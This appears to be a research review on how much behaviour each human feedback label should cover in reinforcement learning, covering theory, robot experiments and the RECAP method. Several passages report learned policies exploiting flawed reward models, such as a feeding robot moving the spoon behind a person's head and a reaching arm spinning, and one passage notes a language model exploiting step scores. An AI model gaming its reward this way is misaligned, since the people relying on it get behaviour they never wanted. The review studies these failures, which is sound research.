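If grades 0, 1 and 2 have scores of 0, 1 and 2, their probabilities are about 9%, 24% and 67%. The system is designed to maximise the average grade. Its algorithm resembles the one by Chatterji's group, except that it is given in advance how its actions change the situation.

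Learning regret again grows with $\sqrt{K}$, up to logarithms. But the bound contains a factor of about $e^{8B}$, where $B$ limits the size of the weights, and this factor is nearly 3,000 even for $B = 1$. To avoid these constants, the paper's grid-world simulations used a much smaller exploration bonus than the theory calls for. The bound therefore can't show that a system learns faster from grades than from yes-or-no labels, even though each grade can carry more information.

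The proof also wrongly assumes that the data can determine all the weights. Adding the same amount to every grade's weights leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so no amount of data can tell the two sets of weights apart. The usual fix is to set one grade's weights to 0, which should preserve the growth with $\sqrt{K}$. The paper also claims, without testing it, that grades are easier for people to give. White and colleagues' test with one expert, in which three to seven grades worked best, is more direct evidence.

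### One outcome or a reward for every step

Other researchers have asked how much a system loses by getting one outcome per episode instead of a reward at every step. Much of this work is about learning from a fixed set of recordings, where the system can't try anything new.

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that using totals instead of step rewards in this setting multiplies the number of recordings needed by at most a power of the episode's length. Their method uses half the recordings to estimate step rewards by least squares, as in the shirt example. It then uses those estimates to fill in the missing rewards in the other half, and passes the results to any ordinary learning algorithm.

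The recordings don't have to include a perfect episode. Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between two options, and the robot in the recordings chose at random. It made each right choice in half the episodes but got all 20 right in only about one in a million. Jia's group show that learning from totals depends on how often the individual choices appear in the recordings. Earlier theory suggested that it might depend on how often a perfect episode appears. If each label is the number of right choices, about two dozen varied recordings are enough to work out all 20.

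A pass-or-fail label can be far worse. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) consider tasks where an episode succeeds only if every step does. For the 20 choices, nearly every recording is then labeled "fail", which doesn't show which choices were wrong. They prove that for $H$ steps, a system may need a number of recordings proportional to $2^H$. By their formula, 20 steps take more than 260,000 recordings before the guaranteed average loss can fall below one success in eight. With a label for every step, a single recording would reveal all 20 right choices.

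The same structure appears in the rule that a stretch of driving is unsafe if any moment in it was unsafe. But the exponential result applies to robots that are still guessing. A robot that gets each of 20 stages right 95% of the time completes the task in about 36% of attempts, so its labels include enough successes and failures to be useful. This is a reason to train a robot on demonstrations before relying on episode labels.

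Ren and Xie also calculate more exactly how much more data a system needs when it gets only one total per recording. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return, it needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ recordings with one noisy total each, while the known lower bound with step rewards is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. For 100 steps ($H = 100$), these differ by a factor of 100. With preferences between whole trajectories, the amount of data needed grows with $H$ in the same way, apart from constants that depend on how sharply preferences respond to differences in return.

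That seems to contradict the finding of Du and colleagues that sums over long segments are about as good as sums over short ones. The difference probably comes from the assumptions about noise. If each step reward lies between 0 and 1 and has its own independent noise, the total over 100 steps has a standard deviation of at most 5. Ren and Xie allow any label between 0 and 100 that is right on average, including one that is always either 0 or 100, which can have a standard deviation of 50. With ten times the standard deviation, the same accuracy requires a hundred times as many labels. Whether learning from a single total per episode takes many more labels therefore depends on how erratic the judge is.

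Systems that can explore also often learn well from one outcome per episode. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) prove that it is enough to have about $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes times two factors, one for how widely the situations vary between policies and one for how complicated the possible rewards and values are. But they also construct a two-step task in which a system that sees only outcomes needs a number of episodes exponential in $d$, the number of unknown reward parameters. With step rewards, about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough. So outcomes may not be enough even when episodes are short, if the rewards depend on the parameters in a complicated way.

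Chen's group also found a problem with fitting a reward model to the outcomes and then exploring as though the model were correct. In the worst case, the system keeps returning to situations that provide no useful information and never detects the model's error. Their algorithm avoids this by choosing an optimistic combination of rewards and values that still fits the data.

### How label errors change with length

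All these theorems assume a given label quality. Du and colleagues apply the same logistic curve to single steps and whole episodes, so their model assumes that a person judges a tenth of a second of video by the same rule as a complete drive.

Small changes to this assumption can greatly change the number of labels needed. Suppose the judge answers at random 10% of the time, the rate that Christiano and colleagues allowed for. Measuring the total for a segment with a total of 2 then takes about 15 labels instead of 10. For a whole episode with a total of 10, the number rises from 22,000 to about 28 million, because the very rare informative "bad" labels are hard to distinguish from the random ones. Random answers therefore increase the advantage of judging segments over whole episodes.

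Scoring whole episodes is more accurate when the typical error in a score is the same however much of the episode it covers. If people's numerical scores are each off by about 3 points, whether they cover a whole drive or a fifth of one, a single score for the drive has an error of about 3 points, while the sum of five segment scores with independent errors is off by about 6.7. This difference doesn't arise in the model of Du and colleagues, where errors grow with the length of the segment.

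Choosing between whole-episode and single-step labels requires knowing how people's errors change as the behaviour they judge gets longer. The user studies so far have measured effort, time and agreement, but not this.

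## Experiments that change how much behaviour each label covers

A few experiments test granularity directly by training the same system on labels that cover different amounts of behaviour. Most used labels supplied by a program, so they can show which labels a system learns more from, but not which are easier for people to give.

The results also depend on what the researchers keep constant. Ten one-minute recordings of a robot folding a shirt could get ten labels for whole attempts or 300 labels for two-second segments. If each method gets only ten labels, the segment labels cover 20 seconds of folding instead of ten minutes. The fairest comparison would give each method the same amount of a person's time, and only Christiano's group came close to doing that.

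### Single frames and longer clips

Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots from comparisons of 1.5-second clips, which contained 15 to 60 steps depending on the robot. They then repeated the training with single-step clips, using labels from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. The robots trained on single steps did much worse and would have needed far more comparisons to do as well.

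The program never misjudged a frame, so the difficulty of judging frames can't explain this result. An answer about a clip gives the reward model information about dozens of steps instead of one. The group also found that people compare short clips nearly as fast as single frames.

Longer clips taught the system more per clip but less per frame, which makes sense if neighbouring frames look alike and one answer has to cover them all.

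The group chose the clip length by timing their raters. Raters spent most of their time on very short clips working out what was going on, so shortening those clips further saved little time. For longer clips, rating time grew roughly in proportion to length, and the group tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true.

An example with invented numbers shows why this is sensible. Suppose a rater takes 3 seconds to compare clips of up to 1.5 seconds, and 2 seconds per second of clip for longer ones. Suppose also that the amount the system learns from a clip grows with the square root of its length. For each second of the rater's time, the system then learns about four times as much from a 1.5-second clip as from a 0.1-second clip, and twice as much as from a 6-second clip.

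By the same reasoning, whole episodes are better when the rater can judge the work by looking at the finished shirt, because cutting the episode up then saves no time. Clips are better when the rater has to watch a half-hour drive, as long as they contain enough context to judge.

### Two games with the same clip length

Christiano's group also trained systems on Atari video games, using 1.7-second clips and 5,500 comparisons from people. In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours. The system never learned to finish the first level from people's labels, although with labels from a program it eventually performed close to ordinary reinforcement learning. The group suggest that short Qbert clips are confusing and hard to evaluate. This is a guess, since they didn't try longer clips, but it's reasonable because a couple of hops show little about whether the player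 is clearing the pyramid.

In the racing game Enduro, the player scores by overtaking other cars, which a beginner driving at random rarely does. People's labels worked better here than the game's own score did with a similar learning algorithm, because people tended to prefer any clip in which the car was getting closer to overtaking. The score doesn't show whether a car is catching up or falling behind until one car passes another.

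Short clips therefore worked well where people could see progress in them and badly where they couldn't. The Enduro result also fits the evidence that people judge a segment by how much it improves the situation, as well as by the reward collected in it.

Results with program-made labels don't always carry over to people, as the two games show. In the simulated robot tasks, a human label was usually 50% to 100% as useful as a program-made one. But people did better than the program at training a four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because the instructions told them to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

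### More segments also means more labels

Du and colleagues made the most systematic comparison, varying what each label covered from a whole 100-step episode to a single step. In their simulations, dividing episodes into more segments helped greatly when each label was a yes or no, but hardly at all when it was the sum of the segment's rewards.

The yes-or-no test used a very simple world. Every situation after the starting point is either good, with a reward of 0.5, or bad, with a reward of −0.5. One of five actions leads to a good situation 90% of the time, and each of the others does so 10% of the time. A perfect policy collects a total reward of about 40 over an episode, and a policy that picks the right action nine times in ten collects about 32. Under the logistic formula, both get a "good" label practically every time, so whole-episode labels can't be used to tell them apart.

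With 20 segments of five steps each, the perfect policy gets a "good" label for 86% of its segments and the other policy for 80%. With single steps, the figures are 60% and 58%. The gap is smaller because one step contains less evidence of either policy's quality. It takes about 17 times as many single-step labels as five-step labels to tell the two policies apart.

Du's group didn't make this comparison for a fixed number of labels. The program labelled every segment of every episode, so across 30,000 episodes it gave 30,000 labels in the coarsest condition and 3 million in the finest. A program can easily supply 3 million labels, but a person taking four seconds per label would need more than 3,300 hours. The experiment doesn't show how a person should use a limited number of labels, but the calculation above suggests that short segments would work better than either extreme in this world.

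### Whole trajectories beat segments in a robot experiment

Kang, Shin and colleagues get the opposite result with simulated robot arms in *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (October 2026). They train a policy to imitate recordings of successful attempts, which vary in quality. A formula scores each recording, for example for speed, and the software sorts the recordings into four groups of equal size. The policy learns which actions go with each group's label. To get fast behaviour, the researchers give it the fastest group's label. They collect 300 new attempts this way, add the successful ones to the recordings, sort all the recordings again and retrain the policy.

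Normally, every action in a recording gets the label of the whole trajectory. In one experiment, the researchers instead labelled each step by the speed of the robot's hand from eight steps before it to eight steps after, a segment of about 0.8 seconds. Because the hand naturally moves faster at some stages of a task than at others, they divided each trajectory into ten equal parts and ranked segments only against others from the same part. They also tried giving the policy both the trajectory label and the segment label.

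In the Square task, one arm has to fit a square nut over a rod. Transport requires two arms. These were the results after nine rounds of collecting attempts and retraining:

| Label | Success, Square | Hand speed, Square | Success, Transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectory | 84.3% | 6.08 mm per step | 13.3% |
| Segment | 48.0% | 4.80 mm per step | 3.7% |
| Both | 71.0% | 5.07 mm per step | 4.0% |

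On Square, the policy asked to be fast at every moment was slower and less successful than the one asked for a fast attempt overall.

Kang and colleagues think that the segment labels still reflected the stage of the task as much as the quality of the movement. Suppose one recording reaches the rod 60% of the way through and another at 75%. Between these points, the hand in the first recording is carefully lowering the nut while the hand in the second is still carrying it across the table. The carrying hand moves faster, so its segment gets the better label, and the policy learns that "fast" at this stage means not lowering the nut yet. They also argue that a policy can raise its local score without getting closer to finishing.

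Another possible reason is that the researchers requested the best segment label at every step, but few recordings can have had that label throughout. If the labels in the ten parts were independent, only about one recording in a million would be in the top quarter in all ten. A fast operator is probably fast in several parts, so such recordings are less rare than that, but the policy still had few complete examples of the requested behaviour.

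The researchers trained each version only once. Other methods that they ran three times on Square had standard deviations of about 3 to 10 percentage points between runs. If the versions trained once vary by similar amounts, chance is unlikely to explain the 36-point gap between trajectory and segment labels, but it could explain the 13-point gap between trajectory labels alone and both types together.

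All the labels were computed scores, so the experiment can't show that people find whole trajectories easier to judge. The policy also learned only from successful attempts, and the label described how fast each one was. Episode labels usually record success or failure, which teaches the robot what counts as finishing.

### Labels that measure the right thing

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) found in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* that very fine labels can work best. They compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments. Six environments had robots that walked, ran or swam, one had a robot arm, and three were driving tasks (a motorway, a merge and a roundabout). A program that knew the true reward produced 10,000 pieces of each kind of feedback.

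Ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations covered segments of up to 50 steps. For a fifth kind of feedback, descriptions, the program grouped similar steps from the recordings into 10,000 clusters and gave each cluster its average reward. The sixth kind compared two clusters. Descriptions and cluster comparisons generally led to the best policies, although demonstrations worked better for the swimming robot. Descriptions were also less affected when the researchers added errors to the labels.

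This result and Kang's conflict less than they appear to, because the labels measured different things. In this experiment, each description gives the true reward for a kind of step, so a policy that collects highly rated steps is doing the task. Kang's segment labels measured speed, and a hand can move fast without fitting the nut over the rod. Fine-grained labels help if they measure what each step contributes to the task. A program with access to the true reward can provide such labels, but people often can't, because how much a grip contributes depends on what happens later.

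Descriptions would also be odd to ask people for, because they would have to score a group of similar moments from different recordings. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions are difficult to collect in practice. The six kinds of feedback differ in more than length, so the experiment can't show how much of the advantage came from granularity.

It does show that researchers can't settle the matter by checking how closely a reward model matches the true reward. Some models for Ant matched it closely but trained poor policies, while some for a simulated humanoid matched it badly but trained policies nearly as good as an expert's.

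### More detail about the same segment

Researchers can also keep segments the same length and ask for more information about each one. When White and colleagues had a program grade 50-step segments, a scale of five or six grades worked better than comparing segments for a two-legged walking robot. For a four-legged robot, two or three grades worked better than comparisons, but adding more grades made the results worse. White's group suspect this was because of where they had set the boundaries between grades.

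*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) introduces R4, a method that avoids fixed boundaries between grades. R4 takes one segment from each grade, adds up the predicted rewards within each segment and ranks the totals. The reward model's penalty is the mean squared difference between these ranks and the grades. Suppose three segments have grades of 1, 2 and 0, and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The penalty is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67, whereas a correct ranking would give 0. The method doesn't require anyone to specify how much better a "good" segment is than a "neutral" one, so it suits people who agree about order more than about numbers.

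In six simulated robot tasks, with a program supplying the same number of labels to each method, R4 learned faster than every other method in three tasks and reached higher final performance in four. Three of the other methods learn from comparisons. Each comparison involves two segments, so a person would have had to watch twice as much to provide those labels. R4 also beat the older rating method from White's group in these tasks, so its success depends partly on how it processes the ratings.

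Eight people then rated 100 segments per task in one or two tasks. They chose how many grades to use, and used between 4 and 12. They often gave different grades to segments with similar true rewards, but the policies R4 trained on their ratings were only slightly worse than those it trained on simulated ratings. They reported an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. None of them made comparisons or rated whole episodes, so the study by Kharyal and colleagues can't show that rating segments is easier than doing either.

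More detailed labels can also make learning harder. In another test by Christiano's group, a program labelled each clip with its exact total reward. On the simulated robot tasks, this worked much worse than labelling only which of two clips was better. The group's explanation is that the totals were hard for a neural network to predict because they varied greatly in size. The theorems about sums avoid this problem by assuming that rewards have a simple form.

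### Features that merely accompany success

Suppose a shirt-folding robot always lifts its arms out of the way after a good fold and rarely does so after a bad one. Labels for whole episodes are then equally consistent with people liking folded shirts and with people liking raised arms. A reward model that learns to reward raised arms will predict people's verdicts almost perfectly, but the robot can then get high rewards by lifting its arms without folding the shirt.

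Researchers call this causal confusion. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied it in three simulated tasks: reaching a target with a robot arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. A program compared whole trajectories by their true reward. The researchers trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons, tested it on new ones, and then trained a policy to maximise the reward the model predicted.

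| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learning algorithm did well with the true reward, so it wasn't at fault. The reward models also scored the failing policies higher than the successful ones. In the reaching task, the reward model gave an average total of 45 to the policy trained with it and 3.4 to the policy trained with the true reward.

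The feeding robot shows how such a mistake happens. Let $d$ be the spoon's distance from the mouth in centimetres, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The reward should fall as the spoon gets further away on either side, as $-|d|$ does. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached from the front, where $-|d|$ and $-d$ are equal. The model learned something close to $-d$. This reward is 0 at the mouth but +20 at 20 centimetres behind it, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

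The reaching robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the recordings, and the reward model learned this correlation. Spinning was far faster than any movement in the recordings, so a small error per unit of speed became a large reward. When the researchers removed joint angles and speeds from the model's inputs, the robot performed far better. This didn't help with feeding, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position, which the model needed.

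The 52,326 comparisons probably cover only 324 different attempts, because 324 attempts form exactly that many pairs. If the program's answers follow a single ranking of those attempts, they contain at most about 2,240 bits of information in total, however many pairs it compares. More comparisons of the same attempts wouldn't have shown the model what happens behind the person's head.

Tien and colleagues never varied how much behaviour each label covered, so their results don't prove that coarse labels caused these failures. Finer labels would probably have helped with reaching, because the arm's speed and its distance from the target vary separately from one step to the next. They wouldn't have helped with feeding, because if the spoon is always in front of the face, $-d$ and $-|d|$ fit equally well even when every step is labelled with its exact reward.

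*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives a related example from the video game CoinRun. The coin the player should collect is always on the right, so systems can learn to run right instead of learning to get the coin. Rewarding the exact step at which the player touches the coin doesn't prevent this, since running right leads to the coin every time. The system needs some levels where the coin is elsewhere.

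Mistakes in the labels made the trained policies worse, and testing the reward model on new comparisons often didn't reveal the problem. In one test, Tien's group had the labelling program choose somewhat randomly when two attempts were close in quality. In another, the program skipped pairs in which both attempts were bad, as a bored rater might. Both resulting reward models predicted new comparisons at least as well as one trained on perfect answers, but the policies trained with them were much worse. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from less data.

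Reward models also fail when their inputs leave out what the rater cares about. In a separate feeding test, robots succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model's inputs included information about the food, and 4% of the time when they didn't. Without that information, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled what was on it. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without information about the food, so the robot could do the task without it, and the 4% success rate came from a reward model that hadn't learned what people wanted.

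### New questions and decisive moments

One remedy is to keep asking questions as the robot's behaviour changes. A person who sees a spoon behind someone's head will prefer almost any other attempt, and that answer rules out $-d$. To test what happens without new questions, Christiano's group used only labels from the start of training, again generated by a program. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never scored, so the same rally repeated endlessly.

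Tien's group also tried penalising the robot for moving away from the behaviour in the recordings, but the robot learned to exploit the combined reward and performed even worse. The group suggests asking people directly which features matter. This could be quick for a feature like the arm's speed, but it requires features that people can understand.

A rater who prefers one shirt-folding attempt could also mark the moment that decided it, such as the two seconds in which the gripper catches the seam. That would narrow the search from 600 steps to 20, and the raised arms at the end would no longer get credit for the fold. But the mark wouldn't separate catching the seam from anything else that always happens in those two seconds.

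The scratching task offers indirect evidence for this idea. To scratch properly, the robot must touch the itch, move far enough from the previous point of contact, and not press too hard. The reward model received the necessary measurements but didn't learn to combine them, even with more data and a larger network. When the researchers added an input indicating whether a scratch had just happened, performance improved dramatically. Knowing when the important event occurs can therefore help more than many extra judgements of whole trajectories.

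A human mark would provide less information than this input did. The input was available throughout the robot's practice, but a person would mark only the recordings they watched, and the software would have to learn to recognise scratches in the rest. Marking also takes effort. The lunar lander volunteers in Koppol's study found marking the best part of a video harder and slower than giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It might be easier to mark where a failed attempt went wrong, such as when the robot drops the shirt, because there is often only one moment to choose.

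### Steps and outcomes in language models

People who train language models face the same choice, but they can often use a program to check the outcome. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) compares two models trained to judge solutions to maths problems, one using people's labels for each line of reasoning and the other using automatic checks of the final answer. When each model picked the best of 1,860 attempts at a problem, the one trained on step labels chose a correct solution 78.2% of the time and the other 72.4%, although their training data differed in other ways too. DeepSeek nevertheless trained its R1 reasoning model (2025) mainly with automatic checks of final answers. Its researchers had tried scoring steps, but found it hard to define a step or to tell whether one was correct, and the model could learn to exploit the scores. Robots'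 results can rarely be checked automatically with so little effort, so the time people spend giving feedback matters much more for them.

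## How robot systems learn from episode labels

In several recent robot systems, people label only whether an attempt worked, and software assigns credit to the individual steps. Some systems divide the label among the steps. Others predict at every moment how the attempt will end, and credit each action with the change in that prediction.

### Dividing one label among the steps

Return redistribution trains a model to give every step a reward, so that the rewards in each recorded episode add up to its label. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, write the loss as

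$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\Big(R(\tau) - \sum_{t} \hat r_\theta(s_t, a_t)\Big)^2\Big],$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the label of episode $\tau$ and $\hat r_\theta(s_t, a_t)$ is the model's reward for taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. This is the least-squares method of Efroni and colleagues with a neural network in place of the table of counts.

Suppose a robot grips a shirt by the hem, pulls, and succeeds, for a label of 1. It then grips another shirt by the collar, pulls, and fails, for a label of 0. Many sets of step rewards have a loss of zero on these two attempts, including these three:

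| | Hem grip | Collar grip | Pull | New attempt: collar grip, two pulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Split B | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Split C | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

All three splits make the hem grip worth 1 more than the collar grip. The reward for pulling is arbitrary, because both recordings contain exactly one pull. This does no harm as long as every attempt has one grip and one pull. But if the robot pulls twice after a bad grip, split C gives it as much reward as for folding the shirt. A recording with two pulls would determine the reward for pulling.

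*Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) includes a proof that moving reward between steps leaves the best policies unchanged if every possible trajectory keeps the same total reward. A learned reward model only roughly matches these totals, and only for the trajectories in its training data, so the guarantee weakens as the robot's behaviour changes.

When one label covers 600 decisions, many ways of splitting it into rewards for each step fit the data. Ren and colleagues narrow the choice by predicting each label from a random sample of steps. They add up the rewards for $K$ sampled steps out of $T$ and multiply by $T/K$. For example, a label of 4 on a four-step episode could be split into rewards of 4, 0, 0, 0 or 1, 1, 1, 1. With samples of two steps, the even split always predicts 4. The uneven split predicts 8 if the sample includes the first step and 0 if it doesn't,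 so its average squared error is 16. Training therefore favours even splits unless they conflict with the recordings.

Ren's group found this preference crucial to the method's results on simulated robots. Its drawback is that the method tends to take part of the credit for decisive steps, such as the one where the gripper catches the seam, and spread it over the rest of the episode.

In the extreme case, where each sample is a single step, a step's reward is the average label of the episodes that contain it, divided by the episode length. The hem grip succeeds three times as often as the collar grip, so it gets three times the reward. Given enough episodes, even this crude rule ranks the two grips correctly.

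Another split gives each step the change it makes in the expected result. *RREDCoT* (2026), a paper on language models, attributes this rule to RUDDER, a 2019 method for delayed rewards. If the chance of success is 80% before the robot grips the shirt and 90% after, the grip gets +0.1. If the robot then succeeds, the remaining steps get another +0.1 in total, but if it drops the shirt for good, the drop gets −0.9. In both cases, the starting 0.8 plus all the changes equals the label.

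A model that assigns credit to individual steps has to use information about what happened during the episode. *ECHO* (2026) proves that no formula based only on an episode's total can distinguish two trajectories that have the same total but deserve different credit at some step.

Discounting doesn't solve this either. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) argues that it gives later actions more credit whether or not they mattered. If credit shrinks by 1% with each step back from the end, a mistake at second 12 of a one-minute fold gets less than 1% of the credit given to the last step. The paper instead traces each outcome back through a graph of the events that explain it. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) simulates what would have happened if the learner had acted differently. In one simulated test, this method needed a quarter as many episodes, although each episode took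 twice as many simulated steps. However, a robot folding a real shirt can't return to second 12 and try the other grip.

### RECAP: from one verdict to a flag on every action

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, applied the idea of changing predictions to real robots in November 2025. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called RECAP for improving a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The robot has two arms, three cameras and a controller that runs at 50 steps per second. A 200-second attempt therefore has 10,000 steps, and a person gives the whole attempt one label, success or failure.

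The software turns that label into rewards:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step, if the episode succeeded} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step, if it failed} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step.} \end{cases}$$

In a successful episode, the return from any moment is therefore minus the number of steps left. In a failed one, the large constant $C_{\text{fail}}$ makes the return much lower. A second neural network, the value function, learns to predict this return from the camera images and the instruction. It divides the possible returns into 201 bins and predicts a probability for each. Because tasks differ in length, the researchers scale the values to lie between −1 and 0.

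The advantage of an action then comes from comparing two predictions $N$ steps apart:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(s_{t+N}) - V(s_t).$$

Suppose the value function predicts that the robot needs 60 more steps to finish. The robot takes 10 steps, and the prediction rises to 70. The advantage is $-10 - 70 + 60 = -20$, because the robot used 10 steps and the predicted number remaining rose by 10.

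| What happens in 10 steps | Expected steps left, before | Expected steps left, after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeve slips out of the gripper | 60 | 70 | −20 |
| Fold goes as expected | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| Gripper catches the seam at the first try | 60 | 42 | +8 |

When failure is possible, the prediction also includes a penalty for it, $C_{\text{fail}}$. Suppose a failure counts as 1,000 steps and a success takes 60 more. With an 80% chance of success, the expected return is −248. A slip that reduces the chance to 70% lowers the expected return to −342, which is as bad as wasting 94 steps. The size of $C_{\text{fail}}$ therefore determines how much speed the robot should give up for reliability.

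When RECAP improves a policy on a particular task, it looks 50 steps ahead, which is one second on this robot. If a bad grip looks just like a good one a second later, the value function has no basis for scoring it lower. If the folded shirt then comes undone at second 60, the method attributes the failure to whatever the robot was doing at that moment. RECAP can therefore assign credit over long periods only if the cameras show early signs of trouble.

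The last stage reduces each advantage to a flag. Actions whose advantage is above a threshold get the text "Advantage: positive", and the rest get "Advantage: negative". The policy learns to imitate all the recorded actions, with each action's flag as part of its input. When the robot is working, the policy always receives the positive flag. For most tasks, the researchers set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own data counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was reliable but slow, they set it so that only about 10% did.

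Imitating only the actions flagged positive improves a robot's behaviour because it favours the actions that are flagged positive more often. Suppose the robot grips the hem in 40% of its recorded attempts and the collar in 60%, and the flag is positive for 70% of hem grips and 20% of collar grips. Positive hem grips then make up 28% of the data and positive collar grips 12%, so a policy that imitates only positive grips chooses the hem 70% of the time, up from 40%.

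The researchers can strengthen the effect when the robot runs by exaggerating the difference between the policy's behaviour with and without the flag. An exponent of 2 raises the 70% to 89%. They keep the exponent moderate because high values can make the robot's movements too aggressive.

RECAP's flags measure expected progress towards a successful end, unlike the hand-speed labels that hurt Kang and colleagues' policies. A hand that moves fast without advancing the task should therefore get a negative flag.

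### What the labels contributed

RECAP begins with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots and tasks. The researchers then fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of the target task, let the robot practise, and retrain the value function and the policy on everything collected so far. During some attempts, an expert takes over by remote control to correct the robot. The researchers give all these corrections a positive flag, whatever the value function predicts.

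| Task | What counts as success | Data from practice |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | Item folded and stacked within 200 seconds | 300 attempts in each of two rounds, no corrections |
| Varied laundry (11 kinds of item, tested on button-up shirts) | Item folded and stacked within 500 seconds | 450 unaided attempts, 287 with corrections |
| Double espresso | Served within 200 seconds with no critical mistake | 414 unaided attempts, 429 with corrections |
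| Cardboard boxes | Box assembled and stacked within 600 seconds | 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds |

For the boxes, the paper's appendix calls the 600 attempts demonstrations, whereas the main text calls them autonomous trials.

Amin and colleagues report that practice more than doubled successful completions per hour for varied laundry and espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with a policy that had already learned from demonstrations of the task. Success rates reached at least 90% on every task except varied laundry. For boxes, output fell after the first round of practice, then rose to twice its original level after the second.

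These gains can't all be attributed to episode labels, because the laundry and espresso tasks both involved hundreds of corrected attempts. The researchers didn't train a version on the corrections alone. The clearest evidence for episode labels comes from T-shirts and shorts, where completions per hour rose by about 50% over two rounds without anyone correcting the robot.

Even that gain probably comes more from the reward of −1 per step than from the labels. The robot already folded these items successfully nearly every time. If 95% of attempts succeed, each label carries at most 0.29 bits of information on average, so 300 labels carry less than 90 bits. The per-step reward requires no human effort and distinguishes fast successes from slow ones. The labels still matter because they prevent the robot from gaining speed by leaving shirts half folded.

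The learning method matters too. On T-shirts and shorts, the researchers gave the same data to two established algorithms: advantage-weighted regression, which imitates good actions more strongly than bad ones, and PPO, which adjusts the probability of each action directly. Both were far less productive than RECAP and hardly improved on the starting policy.

A final experiment used a stricter standard for labeling an attempt a success. The robot had to fold one orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often got this wrong. After two rounds, it succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, this came from 600 attempts per round with no corrections, but the appendix lists about 1,000 attempts without corrections and 658 with them. The experiment shows that a stricter standard can remove a specific fault, but it is unclear whether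 labels alone were enough.

Amin's group point out that corrections disrupt the robot's attempt, vary in quality even when experts make them, and do little to improve overall speed. They stopped correcting the T-shirt robot partly because it had become about as fast as the people teaching it. Corrections can also make the value function overestimate the robot's abilities. If a person rescues a dropped shirt and the episode then counts as a success, the value function can learn to treat drops as easy to recover from, although the robot can't yet recover alone.

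### Other systems that learn from outcomes

Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*, also start from one outcome per episode, a reward of 1 or 0. They leave the large policy unchanged and train a small network to adjust its movements. They train their value function by moving each situation's value towards a slightly reduced version of the next one's, so the final reward gradually affects the values of earlier situations. With a reduction of 1% per step, a situation 10 steps before success is worth 0.90 and one 100 steps before it is worth 0.37. This rewards the robot for finishing sooner without a separate penalty for each step.

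To collect training data, Xiao and colleagues let the original policy act for a random number of steps before the improved one takes over, so the recordings show how to recover from awkward positions. Training one large policy, OpenVLA, on these recordings raised its average success rate from 91.8% to 99.2% on three sets of simulated tasks. Training on the original policy's own successful attempts worked less well, probably because a successful attempt can include clumsy steps that a policy shouldn't copy.

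Robots also need variety in their practice attempts. In *ExToken*, Kong, Qing and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot make 1,024 attempts in each round of training and kept the 512 most varied. Training on these worked as well as training on all 1,024, and much better than using 512 ordinary attempts. This fits the mathematics of learning from episode totals, which requires steps to recur in different combinations.

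On a real clothes-folding task, Kong and colleagues raised the success rate from 75% to 95% with two practice rounds of only 20 attempts each, while an existing method reached 90%. Each test had 20 attempts, so the two methods differed by one successful fold. People intervened during practice here too, so the labels weren't the only human help.

### Software that replaces the human labeller

Labelling thousands of attempts requires a person to look at each one, so several groups have trained models to do the labelling. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) combines two kinds of training signal. For successful demonstrations, the model learns to predict progress, measured as the fraction of the video that has passed. *SARM*'s T-shirt example shows how rough this measure is. Failed attempts have no progress scores, so the model learns from comparisons between whole trajectories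 instead.

The comparisons require no new human labels. A successful attempt ranks above a failed one at the same task, a video of the right task ranks above a video of the wrong one, and a video that runs forwards ranks above one in which part of the action runs backwards. The model receives the same number of frames from both videos, so it can't use length to predict quality.

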